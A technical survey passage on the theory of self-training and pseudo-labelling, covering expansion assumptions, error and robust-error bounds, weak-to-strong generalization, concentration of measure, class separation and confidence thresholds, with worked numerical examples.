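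In Wei and colleagues' first example, each class is Gaussian with variance 1/d in each feature, and B(x) is a Euclidean ball of radius 1/(2√d). Neighbours lie within 1/√d of each other, which is one standard deviation of the noise in any single direction. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among sets of a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the smallest neighbourhood. A set of probability p therefore has a neighbourhood of probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 1). For p = 0.5 this is at least 0.84, more than enough for the (0.5, 1.5)-expansion they state. Smaller sets expand by a larger factor. A set of probability 0.1, for example, has a neighbourhood of probability at least 0.39.

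Clustering a sample by distance would not separate the classes here. With 3,072 features and class means eight standard deviations apart, two inputs typically lie 1.41 apart if they are from the same class and 1.42 apart if they are from different classes. Neighbours must lie within 0.018 of each other, so a sample of realistic size contains almost no neighbouring pairs. The student can therefore benefit from expansion only if its consistency around training inputs carries over to new inputs. For neural networks, this depends on margins across the layers.

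In a second example, the classes need not be Gaussian. A function maps Gaussian noise with d coordinates to inputs with any larger number of features, much as an image generator does, and stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor of κ. With a radius of κ/(2√d), noise vectors within 1/√d of each other map to neighbouring inputs, so the class again satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. The radius depends on d and κ, not on the number of features. If d = 10,000 and κ = 3, it is 0.015, whereas a typical input has a length of at least about a third. The classes must still be far enough apart, which this construction does not ensure.

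### The bound on the student's error

Let dis(f) = P( f(x) ≠ t(x) ) be the student's disagreement with the teacher on unperturbed inputs. Wei and colleagues study a student that minimises

J(f) = (c+1)/(c−1) · dis(f) + 2c/(c−1) · inc(f) − err(t).

The last term does not depend on the student, so minimising J is the same as minimising dis(f) plus 2c/(c+1) times inc(f). When c exceeds 3, the weight on inconsistency lies between 1.5 and 2. The objective thus has the same form as Carmon and colleagues' loss, which adds a consistency penalty to the standard loss for fitting pseudo-labels.

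The central lemma states that err(f) ≤ J(f) for every classifier f. The theorem follows by comparing the student with the true labelling, which disagrees with the teacher exactly on the teacher's mistakes and has an inconsistency of at most ν. Its value of J is therefore at most the right-hand side below, and the minimiser's value cannot be higher:

err(f) ≤ 2/(c−1) · err(t) + 2c/(c−1) · ν.

With c = 6, a teacher error of 10% and ν = 0.1%, the student's error is at most 4% + 0.24% = 4.24%.

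The result has three conditions. Let ā be the teacher's error rate in the class where it does worst.

- ā must be below 1/3.
- Every set that makes up at most ā of a class must expand by a factor greater than 3.
- The c in the bound is the smaller of that factor and 1/ā.

The cap 1/ā exists because a neighbourhood cannot contain more than the whole class, and it limits the guarantee even when expansion is perfect. If ν = 0 and the teacher's error is the same in every class, the bound is at least 2.2% for a teacher error of 10%, 10% for 20%, and 26% for 30%. The condition on the worst class can also rule out a teacher with a low overall error. For example, the theorem does not apply to a teacher that is perfect on nine of ten equally common classes and wrong on 40% of the tenth, although its overall error is only 4%.

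Enlarging B(x) makes neighbourhoods larger, which raises c, but it also brings the classes closer together, which raises ν. The Stanford AI Lab post warns of the same trade-off with data augmentation (training on altered copies of images), which can play the role of B(x). The table shows the trade-off for two equally common Gaussian classes whose means are eight standard deviations apart, with a teacher that mislabels 10% of each class.

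| Radius of B(x), in standard deviations | c | ν | Bound on the student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.02% | 7.0% |
| 1.5 | 9.6 | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| 2.5 | 10.0 | 6.7% | 17% |

From the second row to the third, ν grows tenfold, but c can barely grow because of the cap. The bound then exceeds the teacher's own error.

### Why neighbours correct a wrong pseudo-label

The proof is easiest to follow for a student with no inconsistency. Such a student gives any two neighbours x and x′ the same label, because some point z belongs to both B(x) and B(x′), and so f(x) = f(z) = f(x′).

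Suppose the teacher mislabels 10 of the 100 inputs in one class, and let c = 6. If the student repeats 4 of these mistakes, then by expansion those 4 inputs have at least 24 neighbours within the class (counting themselves), and the student mislabels all of them. At most 10 of the 24 are among the teacher's mistakes, so the student also mislabels at least 14 inputs that the teacher labelled correctly. It disagrees with the teacher on those 14 and on the 6 mistakes it corrected, so there are at least 20 disagreements. The true labelling has only 10, so a student that minimises disagreement would not repeat 4 mistakes.

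For the general argument, let V be the set of inputs that both classifiers mislabel, and W the set that only the student mislabels. The neighbourhood of V within its own class has probability at least c·P(V). At most err(t) of this lies among the teacher's mistakes and the rest lies in W, so P(W) ≥ c·P(V) − err(t). The student disagrees with the teacher on W and on every mistake that it does not repeat in V. Some of those may get a third label, but they still count as disagreements. Hence

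dis(f) ≥ P(W) + err(t) − P(V) ≥ (c − 1)·P(V).

The student can therefore repeat mistakes with a probability of at most dis(f)/(c − 1). The first of these inequalities also limits its new mistakes, since it gives P(W) ≤ dis(f) − err(t) + P(V). Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

err(f) = P(V) + P(W) ≤ 2P(V) + dis(f) − err(t) ≤ (c+1)/(c−1) · dis(f) − err(t),

which is J(f) when inc(f) = 0. In the example, a student with at most 10 disagreements can repeat at most 2 mistakes and add at most 2 new ones.

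The proof assumes nothing about where the teacher's mistakes lie. They may form one solid block deep inside the class, because the proof requires a block that makes up 10% of the class to have a neighbourhood of at least 60%. This requirement is strong, because any part of a class with no neighbours in the rest, such as an unusual breed within a class of dogs, must make up at least c·ā of the class, or 60% in this example.

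### From standard error to robust error

A bound on robust error follows in a few lines from the lemma and inequality (B). Since the student's J is no higher than that of the true labelling,

(c+1)·dis(f) + 2c·inc(f) ≤ (c+1)·err(t) + 2c·ν.

The student disagrees with the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong and the student is right, so dis(f) ≥ err(t) − err(f). Substituting this gives

inc(f) ≤ (c+1)/(2c) · err(f) + ν.

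An accurate student is therefore also a consistent one. Inserting this and the theorem's bound on err(f) into (B) gives

rob(f) ≤ (3c+1)/(c(c−1)) · err(t) + 4c/(c−1) · ν.

With c = 6, a teacher error of 10% and ν = 0.1%, this is about 6.8%, compared with 4.24% for standard error. When ν = 0, the bound is lower than the teacher's standard error only if c exceeds 2 + √5, or about 4.24. (That this matches the percentage above is a coincidence.)

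This derivation treats the lemma as a black box and so counts some inputs twice. The argument behind the lemma gives a better result. Drop the assumption that the student is consistent, and let V and W contain only inputs on which it is consistent. The student's robust errors are then exactly V, W and the inconsistent inputs. Neighbours of V can now escape the wrong label, but only by being inconsistent, so P(V) is at most (dis(f) + inc(f))/(c − 1). Some of the teacher's mistakes may also be inconsistent inputs, which raises the limit on P(W) to dis(f) − err(t) + P(V) + inc(f). Adding inc(f) for the inconsistent inputs themselves gives

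rob(f) ≤ 2P(V) + dis(f) − err(t) + 2·inc(f) ≤ J(f).

So the lemma holds for robust error as well, and the theorem's bound carries over unchanged:

rob(f) ≤ 2/(c−1) · err(t) + 2c/(c−1) · ν.

In the example, the student's robust error is at most 4.24%. When ν = 0, the bound is below the teacher's standard error for every c above 3.

### Relying more on consistency than on the teacher

The bound depends on the teacher's error even when ν = 0. Using the student as the next teacher can reduce this dependence. Suppose two classes are equally common and the first teacher mislabels 10% of each. The first student's error is at most 4.24%, so it mislabels at most 8.5% of either class, and a factor of c = 6 still applies. The bound falls to 1.9% in the second round and 1.0% in the third, and approaches 2cν/(c − 3), which is 0.4%.

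Another theorem by Wei and colleagues does without a teacher. It assumes (1/2, c)-expansion for some c above 1, so sets of up to half a class must expand, but the factor may be smaller. The learner knows the number of classes and looks for the classifier with the lowest inconsistency. A classifier that always gives the same answer would be perfectly consistent, so each label must have a probability greater than max{2/(c−1), 2} times the inconsistency. If the rarest true class is likewise more probable than max{2/(c−1), 2}·ν, the resulting error is at most

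max{ c/(c−1), 2 } · ν,

after the best renaming of the classes. With c = 1.5 and ν = 0.1%, that is 0.3%.

The proof matches each predicted label to the true class in which it is the majority label. It then bounds the set of consistent inputs whose label differs from the majority label of their class. Any neighbour of these inputs that is in the same class but outside the set must be inconsistent. By expansion, there are many such neighbours unless the set is small, so low inconsistency means few errors. Inconsistent inputs also count as errors, so the bound covers robust error. Labelled examples are needed only to name the classes, as with the sign of μ in the Gaussian model. This is Rigollet's procedure of finding the groups first and then labelling them, except that it finds the groups by fitting a classifier instead of estimating a density.

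*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) analyses a student that agrees with its teacher as closely as possible while keeping its inconsistency at most ν. The paper mainly studies changes in the mix of subpopulations, such as breeds within the class of dogs, but its theorem also applies when the distribution stays the same. Each subpopulation must satisfy (1/2, c)-expansion, and within each one the teacher must predict the correct label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ. If c is at least 2 and the distribution is unchanged, the student's standard error is at most 24ν/γ.

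For two classes and a teacher that is wrong on 40% of every subpopulation, the lead is 0.2. With ν = 0.01%, the student's error is then at most 1.2%, and its robust error is at most 0.01 percentage points higher, by (B). Wei and colleagues' theorem does not cover such a teacher. As ν tends to zero, so does the student's error, whatever the teacher's error. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the constraint that the student's inconsistency may not exceed ν, whereas Wei and colleagues' objective allows some inconsistency in exchange for fitting more pseudo-labels. However, Cai and colleagues' result requires expansion for sets of up to half a subpopulation, while Wei and colleagues' theorem with a teacher requires it only for sets as small as the teacher's share of mistakes.

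### What the theorem requires of training

The bounds for J are population guarantees that assume J is minimised exactly and the family of classifiers includes the true labelling. Because J counts inputs instead of measuring a smooth loss, gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Training has to use smooth substitutes, and the proof does not show that training with them reaches the minimiser of J.

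The lemma is less strict, because it holds for every classifier. If the student's J is 1 percentage point above the minimum, the bound on its error rises by 1 point. But the lemma gives only a weak bound for a student that remains easy to attack. With c = 6 and a teacher error of 10%, a student that disagrees with the teacher on 10% of inputs and is inconsistent on 30% has J = 14% − 10% + 72% = 76%. This bound is too high to be useful, even though (B) and the student's true labels might show that its robust error is far lower.

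The guarantee also covers only perturbations within the set B(x) used to define neighbourhood and inconsistency. A student trained with a ball of radius r has no guarantee against an attacker who can move inputs by 2r, even though 2r is the distance over which neighbours share labels. The bound still holds if B(x) is larger than the set of perturbations available to the attacker, provided it contains them all. Training can therefore use a larger set to improve expansion, as long as ν stays small.

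Expansion depends on the shape of B(x) as much as on its size. In the Gaussian model of Carmon and colleagues, the attacker may change each feature by at most ε = 0.25, while the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 562. Neighbours differ by at most 0.5 in each feature, so the 16% of a class with the lowest noise in the first feature has a neighbourhood that makes up only 16.02% of the class. The expansion factor is therefore at most about 1.001. This model shows the benefit of unlabelled data most clearly, yet it violates the expansion condition under the attack it assumes. Wei and colleagues also prove a version in which only sets of the teacher's mistakes have to expand. That version does not require this set to expand, because the teacher's mistakes depend on all ten billion features together and hardly at all on the first.

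## Does real data meet the expansion assumption, and does expansion have a cost?

For Gaussian classes, a formula gives the minimum size of a set's neighbourhood. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so their expansion has to be measured. It cannot be measured by counting the training images that neighbour a set of training images and dividing by the size of the set. Training images lie too far apart to be neighbours, so every set is its own neighbourhood and the measured expansion factor is exactly 1, whatever the true factor is. This result is not evidence against the assumption, because the true neighbourhood also includes nearby images that could have been in the sample but were not.

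Expansion is also a claim that every small set has a large neighbourhood, so a single counterexample refutes it, but testing a sample of sets can't prove it.

### A check with an image generator

Wei and colleagues avoided the shortage of neighbours by using images from BigGAN, a neural network that turns random noise into images of a requested kind, instead of photographs. A generator can produce any image in its distribution, so they could search for neighbours rather than relying on a sample to contain them.

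They generated images of 128 by 128 pixels in ten broad classes, such as dog, bird, car and boat, and trained a classifier on 1,000 images per class. It mislabelled 6.26% of new images. They then took 200 fresh images from each class and adjusted the noise from which each was generated, to find a similar image that the classifier mislabelled. For 20% of the images, the search found one within a Euclidean distance of 19.765. If B(x) is a ball whose radius is half that distance, the set of mislabelled images has a probability of 6.26% and its neighbourhood has a probability of about 20%, which gives an expansion factor of 3.2. The true factor could be higher, since the search may have missed some neighbours.

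Next, they used this classifier as the teacher for 10,000 more images per class and trained a student with a penalty for inconsistency. The student's error was 4.31%, while the theorem's bound would be 5.7% with c = 3.2 and ν = 0. The student also corrected 67% of the mislabelled images that the search had found, not counting those almost identical to their starting image. The closer a mislabelled image was to its starting image, the more often the student corrected it. The student's training data contained none of these images, so this is good evidence that correct labels spread to nearby mistakes, even on new inputs.

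The factor of 3.2 is weaker evidence because it describes a single set, whereas the theorem needs every small set to expand. It also depends on the distance, which was large. The root-mean-square change to a colour value is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 23 steps out of 255. Wei and colleagues report an average change of 0.024 per pixel, but that figure matches the mean of the squared change. They judged by eye that the neighbours were very similar, so the separation failure ν at this distance is unknown.

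Measuring expansion on generated images also can't establish that real photographs meet the assumption. BigGAN passes Gaussian noise through a smooth function, much as in Wei and colleagues' second example of expansion, so some of the measured expansion may come from the generator. If real photographs of a class include isolated groups, a generator that omits these groups or blends them into the rest would hide the gaps.

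### Expansion only where the student needs it

The proof applies expansion only to sets that depend on where some student is right or wrong, and a student from a limited family of classifiers cannot produce every set. Assuming that every small set expands is therefore stronger than necessary. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) build a theory on this observation in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where a strong pretrained model learns from a weaker teacher, which may be a crude rule that leaves some inputs unlabelled.

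Among the inputs of one class that the teacher labels, let α be the share it mislabels. For a student f, let V be the set of inputs that both teacher and student label correctly and whose neighbours all get the same label from the student. Let v be the share of the teacher's correctly labelled inputs that are in V. The assumption is that at least a share kv of the mislabelled inputs are neighbours of inputs in V. It has to hold only for sets V that some student in the family can produce, and only when v exceeds a threshold. Here k is a lower bound on the ratio of two shares and is at most 1, so it is not comparable with c.

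The student labels all of V's neighbours in the class correctly, so it corrects at least kαv of the class. Each correction is a disagreement with the teacher, so at most dis(f) − kαv remains for new mistakes. The student repeats at most α − kαv of the old ones. Within the class, therefore,

err(f) ≤ dis(f) + α − 2kαv.

Suppose the teacher mislabels 10 inputs out of 100, k = 0.8, and V contains 90% of the other 90. The student then corrects at least 72% of the 10 mistakes, or 7.2 on average. If it disagrees with the teacher on 10 inputs, it makes at most 2.8 new mistakes and repeats at most 2.8 old ones, so its error is at most 5.6%.

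The theorem of Lang and colleagues puts this in a form without v:

err(f) ≤ dis(f) + α(1 − 3k/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) · u,

where u is the share of inputs on which the student is not robust. The main condition is that the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust on at most (1 − α + 3kα)/4 of the class. Under this condition v is at least 3/4, so the count above already gives the bound without its last term. If u = 0, the student is guaranteed to beat its teacher when dis(f) is below 3kα/2. The assumption also rules out a robust student that copies the teacher exactly, because such a student would have no disagreements and yet would have to correct some mistakes.

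### Robustness on average

Lang and colleagues also replace worst-case robustness with average robustness. In the more general version of their theorem, the student is η-robust at x if it gives a random neighbour of x a different label from x with probability at most η. If the student labels a random input and a random neighbour of that input differently 1% of the time, then by Markov's inequality it is 10%-robust on at least 90% of inputs. Many students are this robust without adversarial training.

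In exchange, the data must satisfy a stronger form of expansion. The neighbourhood of V must remain large no matter which fraction η of the connections between V and its neighbours, weighted by probability, is removed. Otherwise, the student could change its answer across exactly the few connections that link the mistakes to correctly labelled examples.

For security, the change defeats the main purpose of robust self-training. A student that mislabels 1% of every input's neighbours is 1%-robust everywhere, but an attacker who can choose among the neighbours will find an error at every input, so the robust error against this attacker is 100%. Lang and colleagues state that their bounds allow this. The definition also draws neighbours from the data distribution, so it ignores perturbed inputs that never occur naturally, which are the ones attackers usually construct. The theorem can explain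 why a student is more accurate than its teacher, but a bound on robust error still requires a separate, worst-case bound on inconsistency.

### Estimating expansion from a sample

Restricting the sets makes expansion measurable in principle. A sample gives good estimates of the probabilities of all sets in a family at once if the family has a low VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly the sets can divide up a sample. The sample still contains no neighbours, so Lang and colleagues construct one for each mislabelled input, which the teacher labels correctly. To estimate k for a given V, they divide the share of these constructed neighbours that fall in V by the share of correctly pseudo-labelled inputs that do. This estimate is cautious because a mislabelled input may have other neighbours in V. They prove that sampling error inflates the ratio by at most the order of the square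 root of the VC dimension divided by the sample size, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The remaining step is to find the V with the lowest ratio. Checking every possible set exactly is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known or expected. Lang and colleagues instead train students on many random samples and take the lowest ratio they find. They may miss a set with a lower ratio, so the reported k could be too high.

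They tested the method on IMDb film reviews. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and leaves the rest unlabelled. The student is a linear classifier whose inputs are numerical summaries of the reviews from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. A review's neighbours are its paraphrases. To turn a mislabelled review into a correctly labelled neighbour, they had GPT-4 reword a sentence to include the right keyword.

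| Reviews | Measured k | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds come from a sharper version of the theorem, and the disagreements and student errors are the worst of five training runs. The theory is correct about which class the student improves on and which it does not. But the bounds match the formula only if the student is robust on every input. For negative reviews, the bound would stay below the teacher's error until the student failed to be robust on about a quarter of them. For reviews that the teacher left unlabelled, a related theorem bounds the student's error at 37% on negative reviews and 33% on positive ones, and the actual errors were 16% and 29%.

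The experiment uses one data set with two classes, and paraphrases are very different from small changes to pixels. It shows that the assumption is testable, but not whether photographs satisfy it.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) narrows the requirement further. Hard inputs contain only a pattern that is too hard for the teacher, while mixed inputs contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The teacher labels the mixed inputs well because of the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them. Expansion then has to connect only the correctly labelled mixed inputs to the mislabelled hard ones. The bound has the same form as the count above, with α as the teacher's error on the hard inputs. In the paper's experiments, students outperformed their teachers where mixed inputs were common. This suggests collecting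 unlabelled data from sources rich in mixed inputs.

### Errors have neighbours too

Expansion applies to every small set, including the set of a classifier's remaining errors. Let E be the inputs of class i that f mislabels, and suppose that E is small enough for expansion to apply. Its neighbourhood then makes up at least c·Pᵢ(E) of the class, provided that this is at most 1. If B(x) is a ball of radius r, every input in the neighbourhood lies within 2r of a member of E, which has the same true label but receives a different one from f. An attacker who can move inputs by 2r can therefore cause an error on all of them. If this holds in every class,

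rob₂ᵣ(f) ≥ c · err(f),

where rob₂ᵣ is the robust error at radius 2r. With c = 6 and an actual standard error of 4.24%, at least 25.4% of inputs are open to attack at radius 2r, however f was trained.

At radius r the robust error can be much lower. Suppose that the possible inputs lie more than r apart, with many neighbours within 2r, and that f is wrong only at 4.24% of these points and right everywhere around them. An attacker with radius r then gains nothing, so the robust error is also 4.24%. The gap must be smaller when the data are spread out smoothly. For example, in a Gaussian class where the smallest possible neighbourhood of a set containing 4.24% of inputs contains 25.4% of them, the robust error at radius r is at least 11.7%.

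The figure of 4.24% was the theorem's upper bound for a teacher with 10% error and ν = 0.1%. A student that minimises Wei and colleagues' objective exactly must do better than this, and the reason is again that errors have neighbours. Let E now contain only the errors at which the student is consistent. As in the proof of the theorem without a teacher, E's other neighbours in the class must be inconsistent, so the inconsistent inputs are at least c − 1 times as probable as E. Since every robust error is either in E or inconsistent,

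rob(f) ≤ c/(c−1) · inc(f).

The exact minimiser also satisfies inc(f) ≤ (c+1)/(2c) · err(f) + ν, as derived earlier. Because err(f) is at most rob(f), the two inequalities together give

rob(f) ≤ 2cν/(c−3),

which is 0.4% in the example. Repeated rounds of self-training approached this value only in the limit, but one round is enough if the student's error in each class is small enough for expansion to apply. With two equally common classes, the bound of 4.24% ensures that it is. The attack at radius 2r is therefore mainly a problem for students that training leaves short of the exact minimum.

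The argument can be repeated at larger distances as long as the growing set stays small enough. If the error in each class is 0.4%, the robust error is at least 2.4% at radius 2r and 14.4% at radius 4r.

### Concentration of measure

This growth is a mild form of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, every set of non-negligible probability lies close to almost all of the distribution.

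In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. They prove that if a classifier mislabels a share e of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√n. With n = 500, as in their experiments, this is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.14 for 0.1%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore moves the nearest error only a third further away. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

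*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result to all concentrated distributions. By definition, any set that contains half of such a distribution is close to nearly all of it. Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs and that "nearly all" means more than 99%. Any set that contains half of the distribution is then close to some of the errors, so the inputs far from every error must make up less than half. At least half of the inputs are therefore close to an error, and applying concentration again shows that nearly all of them are. If an input consists of n independent parts, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of them.

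Self-training theory and these impossibility results thus rely on the same geometry. For a Gaussian class, the inequality that guarantees expansion also guarantees that errors are easy to reach by perturbing inputs. Strong concentration within a class could make it easy for a student to correct wrong pseudo-labels, but also for an attacker to exploit any errors that remain.

Photographs may not behave like points on a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classification is impossible. Two groups of researchers have measured how concentrated image data are by looking for sets that grow as little as possible.

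Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, found a set containing 14.2% of CIFAR-10 that grows to 29.2% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. A classifier that erred on exactly this set would have a standard error of 14.2% and a robust error of 29.2%. The adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues has a similar standard error, 12.7%, but a robust error of 53%. Concentration therefore cannot account for all of its robust error.

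*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) found sets that grow even more slowly by searching only among half-spaces. On a Gaussian test case with a known optimum of 84.13%, the method found 84.18%. On CIFAR-10, it found a half-space that grows from 5.22% to 6.28% at 8 steps and another that grows from 5.19% to 7.34% at 16 steps. Prescott, Zhang and Evans conclude that concentration is not what makes current image classifiers vulnerable. They do not show, however, that a learner could find a classifier whose errors have this shape.

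This is encouraging for robustness but not for the expansion assumption. If B(x) allows changes of 8 steps, neighbours lie within 16 steps of each other, and the half-space expands by a factor of only 7.34/5.19, or 1.41. The half-space may contain images from all ten classes, but the neighbourhoods of its parts within each class cannot add up to more than its whole neighbourhood, so in at least one class its part expands by a factor of at most 1.41. If that part is no larger than the teacher's share of mistakes in the class where the teacher does worst, the assumption fails, since it requires a factor of more than 3. Missing neighbours do not distort this measurement, because the distance from an image to a half-space has an exact formula. The formula also counts points in the half-space that are not realistic images, so the expansion among real images may be even smaller.

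The factor of 3.2 from BigGAN does not contradict this, because it involved larger changes to the images and described the mistakes of an ordinary classifier, whereas Prescott and colleagues deliberately looked for slow growth. Restricting expansion to sets that a student can produce may not help, since half-spaces are among the simplest sets and a neural network can easily err on one. Wei and colleagues' weaker condition helps more. It concerns only subsets of the teacher's mistakes, so a slowly growing half-space matters only if the teacher mislabels much of it, for example by getting a whole cluster of inputs wrong.

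## Which margins make pseudo-labels reliable?

A student can correct a wrong pseudo-label only if correct ones surround it. This is more likely when the classes lie far apart and the teacher's mistakes lie near its boundary. Papers on self-training describe both conditions in terms of a "margin", and also use the word for how much perturbation a network's layers can tolerate before its prediction changes. A classifier can have a large margin in one of these senses and a small one in another.

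### The distance between classes

If two inputs from different classes lie within 2r of each other, their midpoint belongs to both perturbation sets. A classifier gives this point only one label, so it makes a robust error on at least one of the two inputs. If the distance is less than 2r, the same holds for any pair with one input close enough to each of the original two, so the classifier makes robust errors on all the inputs near at least one of them. Zero robust error is therefore impossible if the distribution contains such pairs.

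If possible inputs from different classes are always more than 2r apart, there is a classifier that labels every input correctly, even after a perturbation of size up to r. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove this by construction in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Their classifier scores each class by the distance from x to the nearest possible input of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. An unperturbed input has a score of 0 for its own class and more than 2 for every other class. Moving the input by at most r changes each score by at most 1, so its own class still has the lowest score.

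They also measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four data sets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some classes of ImageNet, a large image collection.

| Data set | Usual radius r | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Training distance divided by 2r |
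|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The distances exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. A classifier exists that makes no robust errors on the remaining images. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust errors come from current training methods, not the data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

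However, a gap between samples does not prove a gap between the distributions they come from. Suppose we generate CIFAR-10-sized images by drawing every pixel value at random between 0 and 1, and label each image by coin toss. No classifier can beat chance on new images. Yet because each image has thousands of pixel values, every pair of images in a sample as large as CIFAR-10 almost certainly differs by more than 0.8 in at least one of them, which is about 13 times 2r, whatever the labels are.

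None of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 lies within 2r of a training image from another class, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.03% of new images do. This bound applies only to distances from these 50,000 training images, not from every image that could have been sampled, and adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusion about the distribution also requires assuming that the samples represent it well.

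A true gap would set the separation failure ν to zero, so a student could follow correct pseudo-labels in every class and still be consistent everywhere, but it would not make any pseudo-label correct.

### Confidence thresholds

A common measure of a teacher's confidence is its score margin, the amount by which the predicted class's score exceeds the next highest score. Classical self-training discards unlabelled inputs whose margin is below a threshold. This makes the remaining pseudo-labels more accurate exactly when the teacher is wrong more often on the discarded inputs than on the rest. Amini and colleagues trace the practice to the assumption that regions of low density separate the classes, which suggests that most mistakes lie close to the boundary.

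The Gaussian model satisfies this condition. In the earlier example, a teacher trained on 10 labels had a signal ratio of 1 and mislabelled 16% of inputs. If we measure the teacher's score in standard deviations, a prediction with margin m is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^(2m)), which is 45% for m = 0.1 and 2% for m = 2. The table shows the effect of different thresholds. The last column gives the number of unlabelled inputs, including those later discarded, that the student needs to reach a robust error of 0.1%.

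| Threshold | Share of inputs retained | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Unlabelled inputs to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.9% | 52,000 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 8.8% | 47,000 |
| 1 | 52% | 4.4% | 56,000 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.8% | 160,000 |

A low threshold reduces the number of inputs the learner needs by about a tenth. A high threshold makes the pseudo-labels much more accurate but discards so many inputs that the learner needs three times as many.

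A threshold can also increase the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong if some mistakes have large margins. Suppose 5% of inputs belong to a group missing from the labelled data, and the teacher mislabels all of them with a margin above 2. Without a threshold, 20% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. A threshold of 1 lowers this to 13%, but a threshold of 2 raises it to 25%, because it removes most of the correct pseudo-labels and none of the mistakes on this group.

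Amini and colleagues warn that using a very high threshold means relying too heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased because the labelled sample is small. The best threshold can also change from round to round. Some methods therefore keep a preset share of the most confident inputs and increase that share each round. Another method, for classifiers that take a majority vote, such as random forests, sets the threshold to minimise an upper bound on the error among the retained inputs. That bound is tight when most mistakes have low margins, so the method works best when thresholds in general do.

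Thresholds have a further drawback for robustness because they remove the inputs that are easiest to attack. Suppose an attack can shift the teacher's score by up to 0.5 standard deviations, far less than in the earlier example. It can change the prediction on 24% of all inputs, and the teacher's robust error is 31%. Among inputs with a margin above 0.5, the attack cannot change any prediction, so the robust error equals the standard error of 8.8%. If a learner measured inconsistency only on these retained inputs, it would find none. A student trained only on them would also have no training examples near the teacher's boundary, where resisting attacks is hardest. Since a consistency penalty needs no labels, a learner can avoid this by applying the penalty to every input and the threshold only to the part of the loss that fits pseudo-labels.

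### Learning most from the least certain inputs

Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, analyse a method that does the opposite of thresholding. It retains every input and gives the most weight to those nearest the boundary. They assume two equally common classes with inputs x = yμ + z, where the noise z has these properties:

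- It has variance 1 in every direction, and rotating it does not change its distribution.
- Its density decreases with distance from the centre.
- The probability of a deviation larger than a given size, in any direction, falls at least exponentially with that size.
- Its density along any line is bounded above, and its density in any plane is bounded below near the centre.

Standard Gaussian noise satisfies all four conditions. If the length of μ does not grow with the number of features d and the teacher's error is below a certain constant, then d/τ² unlabelled inputs, up to constant and logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the student's standard error within τ of the lowest achievable error with high probability.

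The student is a linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1, which starts as the teacher's. At each step, the method takes a fresh batch of unlabelled inputs, gives each the pseudo-label ŷ that the current θ predicts, and updates

θ ← θ + η · average of w(x) ŷ x⊥,

before rescaling θ to length 1. Here η is a small step size and x⊥ is the part of x perpendicular to θ. The weight w(x) is the steepness of the loss at x. For the exponential loss, it falls exponentially with the margin |θ·x|. The update uses only the perpendicular part because the loss depends only on the direction of θ, so the student cannot reduce its loss merely by scaling up its scores.

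Let φ be the angle between θ and μ. On average, a correct pseudo-label turns θ towards μ by an amount proportional to ‖μ‖ sin φ, and a wrong one with the same weight turns it away by the same amount. The noise in x⊥ averages to zero by symmetry. The expected turn is therefore towards μ if correct pseudo-labels have more total weight than wrong ones, which is true whenever θ is better than chance. The noise density decreases away from the centre, so correct pseudo-labels then outnumber wrong ones at every margin, though only slightly near the boundary.

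Frei and colleagues show that the squared distance between θ and μ/‖μ‖ shrinks by a small fraction at each step until it is of order τ, and that the excess error is at most proportional to sin²φ. They use a step size of about τ/d to control the randomness of the batches, so training takes about d/τ steps. Each step uses about 1/τ inputs, which gives the total of about d/τ². They note that clustering methods designed for Gaussian mixtures need only about d/τ inputs, so self-training is not the most efficient method here.

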